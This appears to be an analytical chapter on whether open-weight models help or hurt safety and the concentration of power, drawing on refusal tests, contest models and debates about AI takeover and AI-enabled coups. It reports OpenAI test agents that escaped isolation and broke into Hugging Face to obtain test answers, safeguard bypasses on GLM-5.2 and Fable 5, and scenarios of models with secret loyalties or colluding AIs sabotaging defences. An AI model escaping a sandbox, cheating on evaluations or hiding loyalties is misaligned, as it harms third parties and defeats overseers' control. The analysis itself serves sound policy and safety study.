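Tests of GLM-5.2 give some idea of what safeguards an open model has at release. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of the tasks it was given by the safety group SaferAI, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test.

CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers tried publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. It never refused on ten longer tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

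The two findings are compatible if the model reacts mostly to how a request sounds. Such a model would refuse a careless beginner but not someone who describes the job as routine security work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within ten days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its limits. CAISI tested only what people can achieve by wording requests cleverly, not by altering the weights, so its results are a lower bound on misuse.

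### Who does withholding delay?

Even weak safeguards may deter some people, and even a short delay may help some defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put these effects into one mathematical model. It contains a laboratory that has already built a model useful for both attack and defence, and three groups who might use it:

- *sophisticated adversaries*, such as states and organised criminals, who can steal, distill or buy a substitute;
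- *opportunistic adversaries*, who act mainly when access is easy;
- *distributed defenders*, the many separate organisations and maintainers who protect software.

The laboratory can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any. Under controlled access, each group i waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Its chance of having one by year t is

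1 − e^(−λ_i × t)

so the average wait is 1 ÷ λ_i years. Commey assumes that the waits are independent, that the chance of success in any month stays the same for those still waiting, and that a group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't.

Immediate release gives a group the capability at once, but part of that gain would have come anyway. If q_i is how useful the model is to the group, the expected gain at year t is

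q_i × e^(−λ_i × t)

In Commey's illustrative starting case, sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute for an unreleased model (λ = 0.95), and defenders wait 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). After one year without release, 61% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Release therefore raises the share with the capability by 39 percentage points among these adversaries and 50 among defenders. The increase is nearly 100 points among opportunistic adversaries, who have almost no other way to get the capability. Withholding a model works best against the small groups with the fewest resources, and much less well against states.

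To rank the four policies, Commey adds up benefits and harms over time. The gap between attack and defence is

gap(t) = Δ₀ + q_S × X_S(t) − (q_D + η × n) × X_D(t)

and the welfare from a policy is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b − h(gap(t)) − m] dt − L

averaged over the random waiting times.

- X_S and X_D are 1 once sophisticated adversaries or defenders have the capability, and 0 before that.
- Δ₀ is the gap at the start.
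- n is the share of defenders that the policy reaches, and η is how much wide participation adds to defence.
- h turns the gap into harm, and large gaps do disproportionate damage.
- b is the ordinary benefit from using the model, and m is the harm from opportunistic misuse.
- ρ is the rate at which future effects count for less.
- L is the expected permanent loss from something that nobody can undo.

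A head start for selected defenders has value only if they install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the defenders' rate of installation and τ the length of the head start in years, the chance of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S) × τ))

Suppose defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries find a substitute in three months on average (λ_S = 4), and the head start lasts a year. The defenders' chance of finishing in time is 0.5 ÷ 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or 11.0%. An endless head start would raise it only to 11.1%, because the adversaries would usually find a substitute first. With the rates from the starting case, in which defenders take about five months on average, they would succeed 55% of the time with a five-month head start. Faster installation therefore helps defenders more than a longer period of secrecy.

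The head start does best in the starting case, closely followed by open release with safeguards. But the values in that case are illustrative, and Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations. Open release with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with hardly any safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities that each policy is right, and they change considerably with the range of values tested. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide. It also did best in 38.2% of cases when the severity of opportunistic misuse was in the highest quarter of its range, compared with 2.5% in the lowest.

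For hacking, researchers could measure some of the missing quantities, such as how long organisations take to install fixes and how often closed models refuse legitimate security work. For a man-made pandemic, the result depends almost entirely on L, which the analyst has to supply. Amodei and the letter's signatories could use the same equations and recommend opposite policies.

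## Can many weaker systems hold a few stronger ones in check?

Many weaker systems can restrain a stronger one in some contests, mainly where defending is much easier than attacking. If the larger side nearly always wins, their numbers hardly help unless they act together. The weaker systems also have to stay fairly close to the leader in capability and must not all have the same faults.

Supporters of open models often rely on many weaker systems to hold stronger ones in check. They argue that if thousands of organisations have capable AI, a criminal, a company or a runaway system with a better model will still meet resistance everywhere.

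### The good majority

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2023 interview with The Hub that if bad actors get powerful AI, the good people will have more powerful AI because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". His example was social media, where companies already use AI on a large scale to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

LeCun repeated the argument in early 2024 to Perrigo, a journalist from *TIME*. According to *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, LeCun expected "smarter, good AIs" to take down bad ones, much as police and armies do with people. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun answered that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. But the police can call on far more force than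 any gun owner, so his example doesn't show that order survives without a stronger side.

In LeCun's examples, the better-resourced system restrains the weaker one. A social media company, for instance, has more data and computing power than the propagandists it removes. His argument therefore applies best to threats from small groups with downloaded models. It barely covers the case in which the best-funded system misbehaves.

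LeCun has since proposed a way for smaller actors to pool their resources. In a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he described Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would jointly train one open model. Each would keep its data on its own machines and send the others only updated parameters. He thinks such a model could outperform the closed ones. Participants from several European countries, India, Japan and Korea, along with chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, attended the project's first workshop in May 2026. LeCun didn't say how much compute they would contribute, and the project needs a great deal of it to reach the frontier. He also called the dangers of wide access to AI "very widely overstated".

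### Defensive tools in many hands

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considered the harder case, in which the leading AI is hostile. He was responding to "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI whose goals conflict with human survival gains control of the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

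In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in that scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

He gives rough figures for airborne disease. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people at once threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. If the effects multiply, the total is

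4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If the equipment cut transmission by a factor of 18, a disease that would otherwise spread from each patient to 15 others would die out, since 15 ÷ 18 is about 0.8. These figures are guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone has the equipment.

Buterin expects software defenders to win in the long run. Once good tools for finding flaws are widely available, developers can use them to fix programs before release, leaving attackers nothing to find. He accepts that, until then, an attacker who was the only one with a superhuman tool would find many flaws. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. It would help them analyse what a superhuman persuader told them, and would be only slightly less capable than the persuader. He thinks it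 might be enough at first for politicians, officials and some programmers to have such help.

None of these defences has to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

Buterin himself sets out demanding conditions for the argument. Local authorities must control physical security, and they must not be puppets of the leading AI. The leader must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, or to control public information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Someone must also keep up with the leader to some extent. He concludes that spreading AI widely matters for the balance of power, but not that speeding up frontier AI is good as long as it is open. He would still slow the development of superhuman AI, and he calls his arguments speculative.

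### How large a lead is too large?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shares Buterin's worry about building a single dominant AI and about treating open models as simply bad. He also accepts that a friendly rival could block any particular attack, such as a bioweapon, if it prepared in time.

But he expects a lead of six months to be too much. The stronger AI could think of an attack that the defenders had missed, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an AI that really was on humanity's side. He doubts this will happen, because he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

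By that standard, the lag of the best open model in early December 2026 was borderline on broad tests and too long in hacking. But this comparison makes the open models look better than they should. Kokotajlo has in mind a period when AI is rapidly improving itself, and three months would then bring much more progress than they do now.

Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion Kokotajlo started, thinks defenders could survive a six-month delay. Both a takeover and the defences against it would need factories, robots and other physical infrastructure, which take years to build. How much the delay matters therefore depends largely on the kind of attack. Six months is a short time in construction but a very long time in hacking, since Mythos Preview needed less than an hour to turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack.

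The pace of progress also matters, because rivals can stay close if each improvement is small. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin describes the worst case as a sudden leap, such as an algorithm equivalent to having a hundred times as much compute. Whoever found it first could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else and then "take over everything".

Another objection is that the defensive tools might not be trustworthy. In the "AI 2027" ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so Buterin's loyal assistants could not exist. Abram Demski adds in the same discussion that AI would also design the defences. If the best systems were secretly working together, they could supply poor versions of any defences that would obstruct them. Davidson suggests comparing an AI's list of promising defences with one that human experts drew up separately, and treating a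 good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo replies that employees would argue about what the omission meant and do nothing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues that societies rarely build defences in advance. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots before the problem appeared. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview before the public had anything like it, but repairs still fell far behind the flaws it found.

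The weaker systems may also side against humans. Lukas Finnveden expects that several superhuman AIs with bad goals, and none with good ones, would cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. One commenter thought that such an AI might do better by allying with humans against its rivals. Another replied that humans could neither verify nor enforce the deal. Having many AI systems protects people only if some of the capable ones have that goal.

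### One actor against a thousand

Economists have a simple way to think about numbers and strength, called a *contest success function*. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, gives a version for any number of contestants, which he credits to the economist Gordon Tullock:

p_i = C_i^m ÷ (C_1^m + C_2^m + … + C_n^m)

- p_i is contestant i's chance of winning.
- C_i is the amount of resources it commits.
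- n is the number of contestants.
- m is the *decisiveness* of the contest, or how strongly extra resources improve the chance of winning.

If m is low, luck matters a lot and small contestants often win. As m rises without limit, the largest contestant becomes certain to win.

Suppose one strong actor has 1,000 units of resources, and 1,000 weak actors have 1 unit each. The two sides have the same total. At m = 1, the strong actor's chance is

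1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1,000 × 1) = 50%

At m = 2, if the weak actors act separately, it is

1,000² ÷ (1,000² + 1,000 × 1²) = 1,000,000 ÷ 1,001,000 ≈ 99.9%

If they pool everything and fight as one, it falls back to

1,000² ÷ (1,000² + 1,000²) = 50%

Partial alliances give results in between. The table shows the strong actor's chance of winning.

| Organisation of the weak actors | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
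|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate actors | 3% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10 alliances of 100 | 24% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 alliances of 500 | 41% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 alliance of 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At m = 0.5, the weak actors do better separately, as in a search where a thousand people look in different places and a huge team soon runs into diminishing returns. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests "poor-rewarding" when m is below 1 and "rich-rewarding" when it is above 1. Much of the disagreement about open models is about which kind of contest AI will bring.

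Each weak actor wins only 0.05% of the time when m = 1 and all act separately. Their combined 50% chance of winning is good news only if their goals are similar enough that each would accept a win by any of the others.

Full pooling is hard to achieve. If only half of the weak actors join the alliance, the strong actor wins 80% of the time at m = 2. Each member has a reason to leave the effort to others, and the members may later fight over what they have won. Garfinkel (2002), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, modeled both problems mathematically and found that stable alliances can form anyway, partly because members put less effort into the fight, which makes conflict less severe for everyone. Against a single strong opponent that does not reduce its own effort, this would be a serious weakness.

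Assuming equal totals also favors the weak actors. OpenAI was using an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while even a thousand institutes with 1,000 each would have had only 1 million. If they pooled everything, OpenAI would still win 75% of the time at m = 2.

An advantage for defenders changes the result. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a version in which one side is favoured at equal strength. If D is the defender's resources, A the attacker's and φ the defender's chance in an equal contest, the defender wins with probability

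φ × D^m ÷ (φ × D^m + (1 − φ) × A^m)

At m = 2, an alliance with 500 units has an even chance against an attacker with 1,000 if it would win 80% of contests with equal resources. A lone defender with 1 unit would need to be favoured by a thousand to one in a contest with equal resources to have an even chance at m = 1, and by a million to one at m = 2. Buterin's hopes for software imply that such odds are possible. If a program has no usable flaw, an attacker who searches a thousand times more still finds nothing, and it is hard to think of a physical defence that works as well.

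Nobody knows the right value of m for conflicts involving AI. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no measurements for real conflicts when they wrote their survey. Jones's experiments with Hex fit m = 1, but they involved two players and one board game. The example of the thousand actors therefore illustrates why cooperation can matter so much, but it isn't a prediction of who would win.

The losing side may not lose everything, either. Hirshleifer prefers a different formula, based on the difference in resources, for conflicts where there are places to hide, information is poor or the victor is tired. In one of his examples, a contestant that gives up without a fight still keeps about 7% of the prize. He later found, in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), that a balance of power without a ruler can last only if contests are not too decisive and everyone earns enough to survive. If AI makes conflict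 more decisive, a balance that has held so far could turn into a hierarchy.

### How independent are the many?

A thousand systems offer much less protection if most of them are copies of the same few models. The best data on this come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons, it excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

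They found that the concentration of downloads fell sharply and then began to rise again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as volunteers and individual users adapted image generators and other models. Companies of all kinds had about 70% of downloads before 2022, but only 37% by 2025. In the year to August 2025, however, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together had 14% of the downloads of recent models, and the standard measures of concentration were rising.

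Fourteen percent is far from a monopoly, but over 22% of recent downloads came from three groups that repackage other people's models, mostly by compressing them or converting them to other formats. A mistake or malicious change at one of these groups could therefore reach many users who believe they chose their models independently.

Download counts are also an imperfect measure of defensive strength. One download may lead to a single experiment or to a service with a million users. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about a sixty-fifth as many as Inkling 2 Mini, and many models sort text or generate pictures. Such models wouldn't restrain anyone's agents. The site has far fewer capable, separately trained open models than files. The data also end in August 2025, so they don't cover the rise of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

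Independence matters because defences that fail separately are much stronger than defences that fail together. Suppose each of five systems misses a certain attack 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five miss it with probability

0.1^5 = 0.001%

If all five are versions of one model with the same blind spot, the probability is 10%, and adding a hundred more copies doesn't reduce it. Real systems will be somewhere in between. Fine-tuning changes some weaknesses and leaves others, and nobody has measured how often leading open models fail on the same attacks.

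Competing developers may still produce similar systems. Demski argues that hundreds of AI companies would give little variety if they all trained on similar data with similar methods, and notes that one model can pick up another's behaviour from training data. Distillation makes this more likely, because some developers of open models deliberately train on answers from the closed models that theirs might one day have to restrain. Checking for shared data has also become harder. In Longpre and colleagues' data, models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

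Many open models also run on machines that belong to the large companies they are supposed to balance.

### Does the worst, the average or the best system matter most?

Whether more systems make the world safer depends on how the effects of their behaviour combine. Suppose 200 groups each run an AI system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of doing something harmful in a given year.

If a single failure is enough for disaster, as it might be with a pandemic weapon, the *worst* system determines the outcome. The chance of at least one failure is

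1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Each new system then adds to the danger. If one system launches an attack, 199 well-behaved ones help only if they can stop it before it does its damage.

For online fraud or propaganda, the average matters more. Two of the 200 systems misbehave in a typical year, and the others can filter out much of what they produce. LeCun describes this situation when he talks about social media. Adding more systems of the same quality leaves the proportion of bad ones unchanged and gives defenders more help.

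If one system could overpower all the rest, the risk of a takeover depends only on whether that system is safe, so it is 1% however the other 199 behave. Kokotajlo reasons this way when he writes that it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to have bad goals, but never for the most powerful ones. He agrees with Buterin that protecting potential victims is better than hunting down attackers, but thinks it isn't always possible. Societies catch murderers because they can't give everybody body armour, and he thinks superhuman AI is similar.

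Buterin's proposal partly tries to make the best system matter less. If homes, hospitals and software are hard to attack, a bad leading system can do less damage. The same measures help against the worst system, so they appeal to people who disagree about the other risks. Publishing more capable models has mixed effects, since it may weaken a dominant system while giving more people the means to cause a disaster.

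### Prices and switching

Competition from open models already restrains the leading companies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that found open models selling for 70% to 90% less than closed models of equal capability. One of the studies also found that the shares of open and closed models on a marketplace rose and fell with their relative prices and abilities, so customers do switch, at least on a site built to make switching easy.

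The most that a closed developer can charge is roughly

price of the open model + value of the closed model's extra ability + cost of switching

Suppose that an open model does a job for $10, a closed model saves the customer $6 in corrections, and switching to the open model would cost the customer $3 per job. The closed developer can charge up to $19. Once the open model catches up in ability, that limit falls to $13, even if the customer never switches. A lead of a few months therefore lets the closed developer charge more only temporarily, unless it keeps improving its model.

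But this restraint is weaker than the price difference suggests. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although equally capable open models were much cheaper. Customers may value reliability, support or a familiar supplier, or may not have looked for alternatives. Changing models on a marketplace can be as easy as choosing another name from a list, but a bank that has tested one supplier's model for a year has to repeat much of that work to switch.

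Investors may also see open and closed models differently. Björkegren examined 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025 and found that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people, but there are many other possible explanations, and with so few releases the pattern could have nothing to do with AI.

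Competition affects only what companies sell. Customers can leave a developer that raises its prices or refuses too many reasonable requests, but they can't punish a company for what it does with a model it keeps private. Cheap open models may give a company a reason to keep its best system to itself, if using it privately becomes more profitable than selling access at a falling price.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

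A weaker open model helped defend against stronger closed ones in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI's test agents broke in over the weekend of 11 July, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

OpenAI (2026) later explained how the break-in began. The company was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To see the most they could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the filters it uses for the public. The models were supposed to be in an isolated environment, but they got out onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, so they were trying to cheat on the test, not to damage Hugging Face.

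Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses language models to separate suspicious events from routine ones. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then had to reconstruct what a swarm of agents had done. The closed models they tried first did not help, because the developers' filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker.

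With GLM-5.2 on their own machines, the staff identified which passwords and keys the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The job took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also meant that none of the stolen credentials in the records had to leave the company. (Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) credits the Chinese model with detecting the attack too, but Hugging Face mentions it only for the analysis.)

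The agents had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to the police. It didn't yet know whose model had attacked it.

On 21 July, OpenAI said that one of its models had caused the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI then shut down the prototype and gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who took the incident as proof that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender,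 everywhere".

The case supports Buterin on one important point. The defending model was weaker than the attackers but good enough for the task, because working out what an attacker did can be easier than carrying out the attack. The case also shows that a company relying on a closed model may lose access to it in an emergency, when its requests start to look dangerous. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines beforehand, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Developers could also solve much of the problem by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack.

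Owning a copy of GLM-5.2 did not make Hugging Face fully independent. It had relied on Z.ai to publish the model, which happened less than a month before the attack. Its own analysis had not identified the attacker, so it depended on OpenAI to learn who was responsible, and a less forthcoming company might have said nothing. Hugging Face also could not shut down the attacking models at their source.

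The case is also a poor test of whether weak systems can restrain a hostile leader. The agents got in and took test answers before anyone stopped them. They were not trying to survive or to disable the defence, and the company that owned them cooperated once it knew. The defender was an AI company with its own servers and unusually skilled staff. In the comments under Hugging Face's report, a reader asked whether a small firm could do the same analysis with Qwen3.6-27B. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four small desktop machines, but neither had tested a smaller model on a real attack.

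We also can't know what would have happened that weekend without GLM-5.2. Hugging Face might have contained the intrusion anyway but taken days to understand it, or it might have missed a stolen credential and let the agents back in. Companies that fail to detect such an attack can't report it, so the published cases will tend to be those where the defence worked.

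## Does the imbalance help a few people seize power?

OpenAI helped Hugging Face once it knew what its models had done, but people using a heavily resourced system to seize power would not help those they harmed. Open models make it harder for such people to be the only ones with capable AI, but they don't give others the newest abilities or command of an army. A ruler who already commands the army may not need AI more capable than open models.

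### Cheap weapons and costly ones

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, as tanks, battleships and bombers are, tend to be ages of despotism. Cheap and simple weapons, such as muskets, rifles and hand grenades, give ordinary people a chance. Almost any country could make a flintlock musket, and he thought this had helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Only three or four countries could build the atomic bomb, so he expected a few huge states to divide the world between them, with no hope of revolt from below.

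Orwell wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle, it might have ended the police state, but it might also have plunged the world back into barbarism. Bostrom imagined a similar bomb, made from common materials. He worried mainly about barbarism and saw stronger policing, which Orwell feared, as a way to prevent it.

AI partly fits both groups. Training a leading model takes a huge industrial effort, as the bomb did. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and a single copy can run on a server or even a laptop, but running a hundred thousand copies takes an industrial effort again. Which group AI resembles therefore depends on how many copies a job needs. A few are enough to give an opposition party legal advice, but a government that wants to read everyone's messages needs a great many.

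A rough calculation gives the scale. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.6, 1,000 H100-equivalents can run about 1,600 agents on long tasks. A ruler who wanted 100,000 agents working around the clock in place of officials would need

100,000 ÷ 1,600 × 1,000 = 62,500 H100-equivalents

At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, they would cost about $1.5 billion a year. This is only the price of the computing, since Kimi K2.6 couldn't do most officials' jobs. Hardly any opposition group could pay it, but many governments could, including some that couldn't train a leading model themselves.

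Orwell's focus on weapons may also be too narrow. OpenAI argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. One example is the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that also let European navies threaten countries they previously couldn't reach. If AI is similar, the advantage goes to whoever can use it throughout an economy and an army, which depends more on the size of their AI fleet than on access to the weights.

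### Why rulers have needed other people

Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they think will win. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true. A tenth of the army can be enough, even when most of the others would prefer the old government, because none of them knows what the rest are thinking.

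An *executive coup* is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and legislature with supporters and removes the limits on the office one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. He considers mature democracies well protected against military coups but much less protected against executive coups.

Even people who succeeded in seizing power have needed a working country afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it ran the country.

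Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and software could replace officials who might leak a document or resign. Strikes would achieve little if the government could do without the strikers. Governments also lack the staff to use many of their legal powers, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce minor laws against every opponent. If most of the state's income came from taxing AI companies, its leaders would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous.

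The three researchers identify three dangers. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, as when a president insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. They might have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Or a few people might have *exclusive access* to AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Each danger makes the others easier to bring about. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI researcher is also best placed to hide a loyalty in a system.

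All this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power. Such AI did not exist in April 2025, but AI has since come close in hacking. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic rates its Claude Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human security experts. Robots are not yet close to replacing an infantry battalion.

### One path, and what open models change

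One of the routes that Forethought describes goes roughly like this:

1. A single AI project, run by a company or a government, gets well ahead of the others.
2. Its head replaces most of the researchers with AI systems that answer to him.
3. He has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into later models, which pass it on to their successors.
4. The army and the ministries adopt equipment and software that those models designed.
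5. During a political crisis he gives the order. Some systems act for him, and the people who might resist conclude that he has already won.

Open models reduce the lead that the plan starts from. If a free model is three months behind, ministries and companies can use it instead of the project's model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this alternative as a benefit of openness, and adds that more people gain a say in how AI is tested and governed. But the three-month lag is measured only against public models, and nobody outside the project may have seen its newest one.

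Open models do little to stop AI from replacing staff. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that employees who move between companies keep any one lab from getting too far ahead or hiding a plot. Davidson agreed that this evens out the competition, but it can't continue once AI systems do the employees' work.

Open models could help most in detecting hidden loyalties. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists independent auditing among the advantages of open weights, although it opposes releasing the most capable models this way. An auditor can use a good open model to examine code and test results without relying on software from the company under investigation. But the auditor still needs access to the suspect model's weights and training data, which an open model can't provide.

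Davidson also suggests having two independent companies check each other's models. One company's system could steer a military robot while the other's could shut it down. An open model could serve as the shutdown system, provided that its developer had not trained it on the steering system's answers.

Anyone who publishes weights with something hidden in them also risks exposure long afterward. Davidson imagines a company that gives a model a secret loyalty and then, five years later, faces a new test that reveals it. The company would want to lock the old weights away, but it couldn't do that with an open model, because thousands of people would have copies. An open model may still contain something hidden, since most developers withhold the training data and the test that would reveal it may not exist yet.

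Open models don't give outsiders influence over the army. As Davidson points out in the AXRP interview, outsiders can't install their own AI on robots that the government owns. Similarly, they can use their own AI to analyse an automated ministry's decisions and recommend better ones, but that AI has no legal authority to make them.

A second source of advice could matter in the last step. Forethought describes a coup in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that it tells everyone the coup has broad support. A separate model would not give an officer that message. But a model on a laptop would have no access to information about what the other battalions are doing, so the officer could not use it to check the claim.

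Open weights can also help someone seize power. Forethought's recommended protections include models that refuse to help with a coup, contracts that limit what governments may do with AI, and logs that outsiders can review. A government that downloads a model can remove its refusals and keep no logs. This is of little use to the leader of the most advanced AI project, who already has a better model, but it could give the ruler of a poorer state an AI workforce that no foreign supplier can restrain.

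### How short a lead could be decisive?

The importance of a lead depends on how fast the leader is moving. If AI research at the top project ran ten times as fast as today and the best open model stayed 93 days behind, the difference would be

93 × 10 = 930 days

or about two and a half years of progress at today's speed. Forethought therefore warns that a delay of a few months could become "an enormous capabilities gap" once AI automates research on AI. A tenfold speed-up is only an illustration. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twofold, and if open developers sped up as well, the lag in days would probably shrink.

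The lead also has to last long enough for someone to use it, an issue that comes up in Davidson's disagreement with Kokotajlo. Secretly building an army of drones would take far longer than hacking, so it would require a longer lead.

Davidson himself doubts that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems already in place. He thinks it would probably work only if the "more sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence are true. He also sees serious obstacles for a company that tried to gain secret control of an army. An army uses hundreds of systems from different contractors, and he isn't sure that even a very capable AI could design them all so that one person secretly controlled them. Military buyers also already look for Chinese sabotage, so they might find the company's.

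*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the broader objection that concentration alone does not establish a permanent loss of power. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The paper also argues that spreading AI widely is not automatically safe. Forethought explains why soldiers and officials would no longer be a check on power, since machines would replace the people who might refuse. It gives a less complete explanation of why courts, rival companies and legislatures would fail in the years before that replacement.

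The length of the lead may hardly matter for a head of state. If the army's robots obey only the president, the president doesn't need a brilliant secret strategy, and the robots could run on last year's model. Davidson thinks this route could succeed without any exclusive access. It also carries less risk of exposure than a company's plot, because the president can take each step in public and present it as legitimate. Even an open model that matched the frontier would not stop such a president.

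Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He imagined a route with two doubtful steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether to add the company and government routes together. The figure is an impression, so it is weak evidence. His comparison with terrorism is more useful. He worries more about coups than about terrorists with biological weapons, because a great many people want power and very few want everyone dead. Someone who shares that view has more reason to accept the dangers of open models, though Davidson also says it might become necessary at some point to stop releasing them.

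### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models on.

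A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, weaker models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. This is the company's own account of a decision it opposed, but CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

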